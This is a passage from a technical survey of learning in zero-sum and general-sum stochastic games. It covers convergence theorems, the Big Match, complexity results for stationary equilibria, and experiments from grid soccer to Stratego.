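Some learners don't take gradient steps. In fictitious play, for example, players best-respond to past play. Leslie, Perkins and Xu extended a continuous-time version to zero-sum stochastic games in 2020, and Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar published a discrete-round version in 2022. In the 2022 version, each player keeps a separate record of the opponent's actions for each state and combines it with its own estimate of future payoffs, which it updates more slowly. In the example, if player 2 has picked A in 60 of 100 rounds and $w=0.5$, player 1 values A at $0.6\times1.25=0.75$ and B at 0.4, so it picks A for certain. The players'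 beliefs about each other converge to an equilibrium, but in each round they play a single action without randomizing. Fictitious play also requires them to see each other's actions.

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed that requirement. Each player keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of what each of its actions earns and an estimate $v(s)$ of each state's value. It picks actions by a softmax of $q$, with a temperature that sets how random its play is. After an action of probability $\pi(a)$ and a payoff $r$, it updates

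$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')-q(s,a)\big],$$

with a cap of 1 on the step $\alpha/\pi(a)$. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ lets the estimates for rare and common actions improve at the same average speed. The player then moves $v(s)$ towards the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under its policy, in steps that shrink faster than $\alpha$. The players need not know that the game is zero-sum, or even that they have an opponent. Their value estimates need not be exact opposites, so the local games they perceive may not be zero-sum during learning, and the proof shows that the discrepancy dies out.

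Sayin and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge to the true values if the temperature goes to zero and play can reach every state from every other, whatever actions the players take. If reaching them may require certain sequences of actions, the temperature has to stay above zero, and the estimates end up near the true values. For the policies, the theorem covers only weighted averages, and Cai and colleagues point out that the current policies may still cycle. The theorem gives no convergence rate, but the temperature schedule suggests that convergence would be slow. With the settings Sayin and colleagues used in their simulations, a million visits to a state lower the temperature only from 0.07 to 0.066.

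Chen and colleagues obtained a convergence rate by changing the policies gradually. In an inner loop, the value estimates stay fixed, and each player moves its policy a small fraction of the way towards the softmax of its estimates $q$. An outer loop then updates the values, as in value iteration. With softmax policies alone, the number of samples needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, because a softmax can give an action a probability close to zero. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a temperature of 0.1, their lower bound on an action's probability is about $10^{-87}$. Mixing in a small share of uniformly random play reduces the number of samples to about $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

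*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) drops both the softmax and the nested loops. Each player has three components that learn at different speeds. A fast critic estimates $q$ with the same division by $\pi(a)$, the policy moves towards the best action according to that critic, and a slow critic updates the values. A fixed share $\epsilon$ of play is uniformly random.

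The policies converge to an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to $\epsilon$. Donmez and colleagues treat the random play as part of the rules, as if players sometimes slipped and took an action they hadn't chosen. If both players mix enough at equilibrium, they can adjust their choices to make up for the slips. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a player in the example game can choose A with probability 0.4316 and, after slips, play it with the equilibrium probability of 0.4384. But in a game where one action is always best, the player still takes the other action 5% of the time. The same learning rule also converges when all players receive the same payoff, so a player can use it without knowing whether it faces an opponent or a partner. Zhang's faster method can't be used this way, because player 2 has to assume that its payoff is the opposite of player 1's.

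## Which features of Shapley's game do the results need?

The convergence theorems for gradient methods rely on four features of the model: future payoffs are discounted, the game is zero-sum, there are only two players, and both see the current state. Without discounting, a player may have no good stationary policy. If the game is not zero-sum or has more than two players, stationary equilibria still exist, but computing one can be hard even when the rules are known.

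### No discounting: the Big Match

Without discounting, the Shapley operator is no longer a contraction and the sum of the payments can be infinite. The players therefore compare average payments per round over a very long game. Gillette introduced the standard example of such a game, the Big Match, in 1957, and Blackwell and Ferguson solved it in 1968.

It starts as the matching game, but the first time player 1 picks A, that round's payment repeats forever, whatever the players do afterwards.

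| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Player 1 picks B | 0, play goes on | 1, play goes on |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 per round by tossing a fair coin every time. Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that the value per round is 1/2 for every discount factor and for every known number of rounds. With discount factor $\gamma$, player 1's optimal policy picks A with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is 1/11 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 1/101 for $\gamma=0.99$. This probability goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but a player 1 who never picks A earns nothing against a player 2 who always picks A.

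No other stationary policy does better. If player 1 gives A any positive probability, it will eventually pick A, and if player 2 always picks B, player 1 earns nothing from then on. Against this opponent, the policy that is optimal for $\gamma=0.99$ earns 1 in each of about 100 rounds and then 0 forever, which averages about 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds.

A gradient method over stationary policies therefore has no optimal policy to find. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick A. For any $p>0$, the long-run average payment is $q$, so player 1's gradient is zero. At $p=0$ the payment jumps to $1-q$. Player 1 can thus earn at least 1/2 against any $q$, and player 2 can hold the payment to 0 against any $p$, so every pair of stationary policies has a duality gap of at least 1/2.

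Letting the probabilities change over time doesn't help if player 1 fixes them in advance. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a round $n$ such that the chance of player 1 first picking A after round $n$ is below $\varepsilon$. Player 2 can pick B up to round $n$ and A from then on. Player 1 then wins in the long run only if its first A comes after round $n$, so its long-run average is below $\varepsilon$.

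### A strategy with memory

Blackwell and Ferguson's solution lets player 1 react to player 2's past choices. Let $m$ be the number of times player 2 has picked B minus the number of times it has picked A, and let $M$ be a whole number that player 1 chooses in advance. In each round, player 1 picks A with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

If player 2 mostly picks B, player 1 collects the payments and rarely risks A. If player 2 mostly picks A, player 1 earns little for now but becomes more and more likely to pick A and win permanently.

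To explain why this works, we can value player 1's position at 1/2 while play continues, and at 1 or 0 once player 1 has picked A. Renault shows by induction that the average value of the position after any number of rounds is at least $\frac{M}{2(M+1)}$. With $M=9$, this bound is 0.45, and player 1 picks A in the first round with probability 0.01.

- If player 2 picks A, player 1 wins with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues as if $M$ were 8, which is worth 4/9. The average is $0.01+0.99\times\tfrac49=0.45$.
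- If player 2 picks B, player 1 loses with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues as if $M$ were 10, which is worth 5/11. The average is $0.99\times\tfrac5{11}=0.45$.

The payments before player 1 picks A also average close to 1/2 or more, because player 2's As can never outnumber its Bs by more than $M$. Over $T$ rounds, player 1 therefore averages at least $0.45-4.5/T$ against any opponent. A larger $M$ brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but requires more rounds to get there.

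Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman prove in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* that player 1 can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as it likes by using the round number and a memory with only two states. Neither the round number alone nor a finite memory alone guarantees more than the lowest payoff.

### What Mertens and Neyman proved

*Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) extended this result to every game with finitely many states and actions. Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that the discounted values, measured per round, approach a limit $v$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Mertens and Neyman proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are a strategy for each player and a number $N$ such that, in any game longer than $N$ rounds, player 1's strategy secures an average payoff of at least $v-\varepsilon$ and player 2's holds the average to at most $v+\varepsilon$.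 The players don't need to know how long the game will last.

In Renault's version of the proof, player 1 always plays an optimal policy for some discounted game but keeps changing the discount factor. Player 1 raises $\gamma$, and so plays more patiently, when payments exceed the value of its current position, and lowers $\gamma$ when they fall short. In the Big Match, this means player 1 picks A less often while player 2 keeps picking B, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. The players must therefore see the payments as they go, which Attia and Oliu-Barton point out is unnecessary in discounted games.

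Some undiscounted games do have optimal stationary policies. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, lists turn-based games, games in which one player controls the transitions, and irreducible games, where play eventually gets from any state to any other under every pair of stationary policies. Irreducibility resembles the hitting-time assumption behind Zhang's theorem, an assumption that the Big Match violates.

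Stationary solutions are also more robust to how the rounds are weighted. Neyman considers weightings whose result stays the same when all payments shift by one round. Such a weighting can ignore everything except rare but ever longer stretches of play. If both players have optimal stationary policies, these remain optimal under every such weighting. The Big Match has no value under at least one of them, because player 1 can't guarantee more than 0 and player 2 can't keep player 1's payoff below 1/2.

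### Payoffs that are not opposite

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to zero. With a single state, such a game is a table with two payoffs in each cell, and even then finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest problems, the PPAD-complete ones.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is an easier target in a game with a single payoff table. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player its own action, and neither player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Traffic lights work roughly this way. Linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, and the average joint play of low-regret learners approaches one.

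*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that this easier target doesn't help if the policies must be stationary. A small game, of a kind that Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman introduced in 2006, shows why. It has two states and $\gamma=1/2$, and only one player has a choice in each state.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
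|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too. If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and then player 2 prefers to keep as well, which is the first case again. In the only stationary equilibrium, each player sends with probability 0.4. Players never need to randomize like this in a zero-sum game where they take turns.

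Value iteration fails here. Working backwards from a known last round, it gives each player a clear best action at every step, but the actions never settle. With two rounds left, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps; with three left, both send; with four left, only player 2 sends; and with five left, both keep. This cycle repeats every four rounds.

Daskalakis and Golowich's construction with Zhang links many such dependencies into a circuit, in which the probability of an action in one state plays the role of a variable and the incentives in other states play the role of gates. Since only one player acts in each state, correlation is useless, and a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem needs only two players who take turns, with a discount factor and an accuracy that stay fixed as the game grows. It has two versions:

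- If no player may gain from any state, finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard without further assumptions.
- If no player may gain on average over the starting states, the same holds under the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. According to this conjecture, a certain circuit problem remains hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in turn-based games with a constant discount factor. The proof requires the number of players to grow with the size of the game, but each player controls only one state and receives payments in at most four. They also proved that the problem is in PPAD even with simultaneous moves, so it is no harder than finding an equilibrium of a game played once from a single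 payoff table. If each player receives payments only in one state that it controls, always with the same sign, a fast algorithm finds an equilibrium without randomization.

The hardness disappears if policies may depend on the round number and the players accept a coarse correlated equilibrium. With $\gamma=0.9$, everything after round 46 carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a computer can treat round 46 as the last and work backwards. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a learning method for players who don't know the rules. It needs a polynomial number of samples, while earlier methods for round-dependent policies needed a number exponential in the number of players. V-learning methods are also efficient but produce policies that depend on the history of play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that players need a shared source of randomness to carry out either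 kind of solution.

### Independent learners in general-sum games

In general-sum games, having all players run the same method doesn't always make low regret achievable. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, study games with a fixed number of rounds, repeated over many episodes. They prove that no fast algorithm gives every player low regret when all players run it independently, unless PPAD-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms. This holds for a small constant number of players, even if the algorithm's designer knows the rules. If the rules are unknown, any such method needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players, no matter how much computation it uses.

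In outline, the proof turns a successful learner into a solver for Nash equilibria. The players repeat a hard general-sum table for $H$ rounds per episode and use policies $1,\dots,T$ over $T$ episodes. A player can deviate to one fixed strategy with memory. It doesn't know which of the $T$ episodes it is in, but it can infer this from the opponents' early actions and predict their next ones. Not knowing the episode lowers its payoff by only about $\sqrt{H\log T}$ over the $H$ rounds, which is about 0.04 per round with $H=10{,}000$ and a million episodes. The player can therefore respond almost as well as if it knew its opponents' current mixed strategies. If all players nonetheless have low regret, their strategies in some round must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the table.

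The argument uses regret against strategies that can depend on earlier rounds of the episode. If regret is instead measured against policies that depend only on the state and the round number, independent learners can achieve low regret in general-sum games.

### More than two players

With three or more players, the zero-sum condition does not help by itself. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. This does not change the equilibria.

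A useful restriction is that the payoffs come from pairwise contests. In a zero-sum network game, each player $i$ has a set $\mathcal N_i$ of neighbours, plays one contest against each of them, and uses the same action in all contests:

$$r_i(s,a)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}r_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j),\qquad \sum_i r_i(s,a)=0.$$

The total is zero, but a single contest need not be.

In a network game with one state, every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium if each player keeps its own action probabilities from the mediator's distribution but draws its action independently. Each contest involves only one opponent, so removing the correlation among the others doesn't change what a player can earn by deviating. Under the mediator, no player's best deviation earns more than its payoff, and the payoffs add up to zero, so the best deviations earn at most zero in total. Payoffs also add up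 to zero under independent play, so the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most zero. Since no player's possible gain can be negative, each is zero.

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) extended this collapse to games with several states. A player can therefore use any algorithm that finds coarse correlated equilibria with policies based on the state and the round number. The transitions must also be restricted, because otherwise the value of the next state could depend on three or more actions at once. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, one player is picked at random in each round, with probabilities that depend on the state, and that player's action determines the next state. Any player who can be picked must be a neighbour of everyone else.

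If such games have a known last round, a computer can solve them efficiently by working backwards. Without one, finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard, as Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar proved in 2023. The game of keeping and sending shows how this hardness can arise. If a third player is added who pays the other two, the payoffs in each state still depend on only one player's action, so they split into pairwise contests. The result is a zero-sum network game with the same circular incentives. Any two-player turn-based game can be converted in this way, so the hardness of finding stationary equilibria carries over to zero-sum network games.

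Individual players in such a network also need not have a value. Suppose player 1 earns 0 whatever it does, but its action decides whether player 2 pays 1 to player 3 or the reverse. Both actions are equilibria, and player 2 receives −1 in one and 1 in the other, so the Shapley operator is not well defined.

For games with $H$ rounds, $N$ players and $A$ actions each, Ma proved in September 2026 that the players' current policies converge. All players update at once with optimistic multiplicative weights and an entropy bonus, while slowly updated estimates track the value of every contest. The policies reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ after about

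$$\frac{N^2H^3\log A}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations, up to logarithms. Here the gap is the most that any one player can gain. The dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ matches the two-player result of Cen and colleagues. The theorem assumes that everyone knows the payments and transition probabilities and announces its policy after each update, so it doesn't cover players who learn from samples. With three players, five rounds, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponential factor in the bound halves only about every 70,000 iterations.

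### One player controls the transitions

If only one player's actions affect the next state, the action frequencies available to that player no longer depend on the opponent, and the zero-sum game becomes almost as simple as a matrix game.

Take the variant of the matching game in which play continues with probability 1/2 whenever player 2 picks A. Let $\mu$ be the expected number of times player 2 picks A before the game ends, which can be anything from 0 to 2. Player 2 then picks B $1-\mu/2$ times on average. If player 1 picks A with probability $p$, its expected total is

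$$p\,\mu+(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big).$$

This total is linear in $p$ and in $\mu$. At equilibrium, $p=1/3$ and $\mu=2/3$, and the total equals the game's value of 2/3. The regret theorem for matrix games now applies directly if player 2 averages its frequencies instead of its probabilities.

In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) observe that this makes low-regret learning efficient even in general-sum games. The controller learns over frequencies and the other players learn over policies. Their average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which a shared random draw at the start selects every player's policy for the whole game.

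If the mediator's recommendations must depend only on the current state, the problem is hard again. Farina and colleagues proved in July 2026 that it is PPAD-complete for two players with two actions each, at any fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1 and a fixed accuracy. As in the 2022 theorem, the result is unconditional if no player may gain by deviating from any state, but it depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture if the players consider only the average over starting states. The hardness requires both players to affect the payments, because a fast algorithm exists when one player controls only the transitions and the other only the payments.

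The earlier hardness proofs relied on turn-based games, where coarse correlated equilibria reduce to Nash equilibria. When a single player controls the transitions, the same reduction makes the problem easy, because optimistic policy gradient then finds a stationary Nash equilibrium. This result covers two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum network games in which the same player has control throughout. It does not cover the hard network games, because control in those games passes from one player to another.

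### Hidden information

In Shapley's model, both players see the state, so a policy can depend on it. Suppose instead that chance picks one of two payoff tables at the start, and only player 1 learns which. In the first table, player 1 receives 1 only if both players pick A, and in the second, only if both pick B. The same table applies in every round, and player 2 sees player 1's actions but not the payments.

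In a single round, player 1 can use its knowledge and earn 1/2 on average. Over many rounds, using that knowledge reveals the table to player 2. If player 1 always picks A in the first table, player 2 soon picks B every time and player 1 earns nothing. In the long run, player 1 does best by ignoring what it knows and tossing a fair coin to choose its action, which earns only 1/4 per round.

The right action therefore depends on what player 2 believes about the table, which depends on the history of play. Treating the belief as the state gives infinitely many states, and player 2 can update its belief only if it knows player 1's strategy. The learning methods above can therefore no longer use Shapley's finite set of local games. Without discounting, the game may not even have a value. Sorin, in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)*, studied games like the Big Match in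 which one player has private information. In these games, what player 1 can guarantee may differ from what player 2 can hold it to, and the limit of the values for longer and longer games may be a transcendental function, one that no polynomial equation defines.

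## What have experiments shown?

In small games, learners that treat the opponent as fixed either cycle or settle on policies that a trained opponent beats every time. Adjusting their learning rate according to how well they are doing brings them much closer to equilibrium. In larger games with hidden information, ordinary policy gradient methods with a large bonus for random play have matched or beaten more specialized algorithms.

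### Grid soccer

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested learners on a small soccer game. Two players occupy different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. Each round, both players simultaneously choose to move north, south, east or west or to stay put, and the computer carries out the moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the opponent's square stays where it is, and the opponent gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point and restarts the game. The game has 760 combinations of positions and ball possession and a discount factor of 0.9. A defender can stop any predictable attacker forever by standing where the attacker wants to go, so good play requires randomizing.

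Littman's method, minimax-Q, keeps a table $Q(s,a,b)$ for each state, an estimate of the local game. After each round the player updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,V(s')\big].$$

Minimax-Q solves the table of action-pair values for state $s$ by linear programming, which gives its new policy there and the new value $V(s)$. This is value iteration with sampled play in place of known rules, and it requires the player to see the opponent's actions. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number per state and action and picks the action with the highest number, as if the opponent were a fixed part of the environment.

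Littman trained each method for a million steps against a random player and, separately, for a million steps against a copy of itself. He then froze the four policies and tested each against a random player, a deterministic player with hand-written rules, and a challenger (a Q-learner trained to beat that frozen policy). The table shows the percentage of completed games that each frozen policy won.

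| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written player | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Q-learner trained against itself did best against the two fixed opponents, but it lost all of its roughly 1,200 games against its challenger. Littman found that its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-written player, and thought a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result. Win rates against fixed opponents are therefore a poor measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium.

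An equilibrium policy would at least break even against any challenger, so minimax-Q had not converged either. Its tables have 19,000 entries, so a million steps update each entry about 53 times on average. The true worst-case win rate may be lower than the one in the bottom row, because a better-trained challenger might have won more often.

### Win or learn fast

Gradient learners can randomize, but in the one-round matching game their strategies circle the equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action half the time. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, proposed a rule called "win or learn fast" (WoLF). A player takes small steps while its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would, and large steps otherwise.

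In the matching game, a player is winning in this sense exactly when its gradient pushes it away from the fair coin. Each player therefore moves away from the fair coin slowly and returns quickly. Let $r<1$ be the small learning rate divided by the large one. With infinitely small steps, the players follow an arc of an ellipse in each quarter turn. Each arc multiplies their distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt r$, so a full turn multiplies it by $r^2$. With $r=1/2$, the distance falls to a quarter per turn. With finite steps and learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05, the usual outward drift cancels part of this reduction, but the distance still falls to about 40% per turn. Under plain GDA with a rate of 0.1, it nearly doubles.

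Bowling and Veloso proved that infinitely small WoLF steps converge in every two-player, two-action matrix game. Their argument also works in the example game, where play continues with probability 1/2 after A, A. In that game, the sum $\psi(p)/\eta_1+\psi(q)/\eta_2$ from the analysis of GDA stays constant within each quarter turn, or falls if a player is held at the edge. Each quarter turn therefore multiplies $\psi$, measured for whichever player is then away from equilibrium, by at most $r$, so the players converge from every starting point.

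WoLF uses unequal speeds differently from the convergence proofs. In the method of Daskalakis and colleagues, the same player is slow throughout, the guarantee covers only that player, and for an accuracy of 0.1 the fast player's learning rate is about 30,000 times the slow one's. With WoLF, both players follow the same rule and change speed every quarter turn around the equilibrium, and a ratio of 2 is enough to bring both to equilibrium in the matching game. No pair of constant learning rates can do this, and WoLF succeeds because its rates depend on the players' current strategies. But the rule requires each player to know an equilibrium strategy, and the 2001 theorem doesn't cover games with several states.

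Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, tested a practical version without this requirement, in which learning is uncoupled and uses bandit feedback. Each player estimates the values of its actions by Q-learning and shifts a little probability towards the action with the highest estimated value. It counts as winning if, by its own estimates, its current policy earns more than the average of its past policies.

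In the matching game and in rock-paper-scissors, players with a fixed learning rate circled the equilibrium for a million rounds without approaching it. With WoLF and a ratio of 2, they spiralled in towards it. Bowling shows one run of each, which he describes as typical. In a three-player version of the matching game, which is not zero-sum, the players converged with a ratio of 3 but not with a ratio of 2.

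Bowling also repeated Littman's soccer test, with a learning-rate ratio of 4. Learners that circle an equilibrium may be close to it at one moment and far from it soon after. He therefore kept training for 250,000 steps after the first million, tested the policy against a new challenger every 50,000 steps, and counted only the worst result. Over fifty runs, WoLF did better than the same method with either of its two learning rates held fixed, so the gain came from switching between them at the right time. Doubling the training improved WoLF further, while the fixed-rate learners had hardly improved even after three million steps.

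WoLF came about as close to breaking even as minimax-Q, although minimax-Q uses the opponent's actions and solves a linear program after every step. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different schedules for lowering the learning rate. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) also reports results for stochastic games in which the two players use different learning methods.

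### When the policy is not a table

The convergence theorems apply when each player has a separate probability for every action in every state. Bowling's thesis also reports experiments on a game too large for that, the card game Goofspiel. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to $n$, and a third set of cards is turned up one at a time. The players bid one card each at the same time, and the higher bid wins the points on the upturned card. Both players then see the bids, so they always know the state, and Goofspiel is a game of Shapley's type with a known last round.

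Bowling used policy gradient with about a million parameters shared across similar situations. After 40,000 games of self-play, the WoLF version did better against challengers in the 4-, 8- and 13-card games than random play or either fixed learning rate, averaged over thirty runs. It was still far from equilibrium. In the 13-card game, even the best learner lost to its challenger by more than a tenth of the 91 points available.

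Sharing parameters also limits which policies a player can use. Bowling constructed a zero-sum stochastic game that has no equilibrium under such a limit, even though each player still has a policy with the best possible worst case. Neural networks share parameters too, so learners that use them may have no equilibrium to converge to. Gradient domination, which ensures that gradient learners stop only at equilibria, can also fail for them.

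### Seven algorithms in five games with hidden information

Self-play with plain gradient methods can cycle, so many researchers built specialized algorithms for neural networks. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared these with ordinary policy gradient methods in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They used five games, which were a version of liar's dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players don't see each other's moves.

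The five test games are only indirectly relevant to Shapley's. In Shapley's games, the only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's current action. In the test games, the players never share a common state, so a good policy has to depend on everything a player has seen so far. Each game has between 6 and 27 million possible histories of this kind.

The games are still small enough for a computer to find an exact best response, so Rudolph and colleagues could measure exploitability (half the duality gap from the start of the game) without relying on challengers. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting, then ran the best five settings ten more times each. They did 7,000 runs in total, each ten million steps long.

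| Algorithm | How it learns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of each update | Lowest overall, and roughly equal |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a different form of regularization | Close in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Best responses to the average of past policies | Close in some games, usually worse |
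| PSRO | Best responses to an equilibrium mixture of past policies | Mostly much worse, though some runs solved one version of Hex |
| ESCHER | Regret minimization in every situation | Much worse in all five games |

Magnetic mirror descent links these results to the theory. If $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$, the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ maximizes

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

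where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, and the last one keeps it close to the current policy. If $\rho$ is uniformly random, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_t(a)^{1-\eta'\tau}\,e^{\eta' q(a)},\qquad\eta'=\frac{\eta}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

This is the regularized multiplicative-weights update of Cen and colleagues without the optimistic forecast.

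Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave ordinary policy gradient methods too small an entropy bonus, since their own settings used a larger one than is common when training a single learner. The result fits the prediction that regularization suppresses cycling, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, and R-NaD, which also uses regularization, usually did worse.

The ranking is less certain than one might expect from the number of runs. Four of the five games are similar, and fictitious play, best-response mixtures and regret minimization are each represented by only one algorithm, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving after ten million steps. The team had also expected this outcome, and two of its members had helped invent magnetic mirror descent. They published all their settings and code so that others could check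 the tuning.

### Stratego

Self-play with a shrinking bonus has also produced the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained their program, Ataraxos, on 163 million games against itself for less than \$8,000. Ataraxos then beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses from game to game.

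Sokota and colleagues used a training schedule similar to the one that Zeng and colleagues analysed for Shapley's games and tested in small simulations. It starts with strong regularization and large updates, and both shrink as powers of the training time. When Sokota and colleagues lowered the regularization too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. When they lowered it too slowly, play stayed weak. Keeping either the regularization or the learning rate constant made a clear difference in three training runs each, though the team didn't retune the other settings.

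They also compared the current network with a running average of its parameters that gives recent versions the most weight. The average played as well or slightly better, and its strength varied less between training runs. But the current network was also strong, which fits the theory that regularization makes the latest policies usable without averaging. The comparison is not an exact test, because averaging a network's parameters differs from averaging the probabilities it produces.

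Large updates can be harmful even when they improve play against the program itself. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options against its own policy, and makes one more regularized update, which includes a penalty for moving away from the trained policy. This raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because the program fitted its moves too closely to its own policy, which other opponents don't follow.

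Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of this size, so the match results don't show how far Ataraxos is from equilibrium. None of these experiments tests the convergence rates in the theorems, either. Even for a small game, Zhang's bound can require more than $10^{17}$ rounds, while Ataraxos trained for about $2\times10^{11}$ steps in total.
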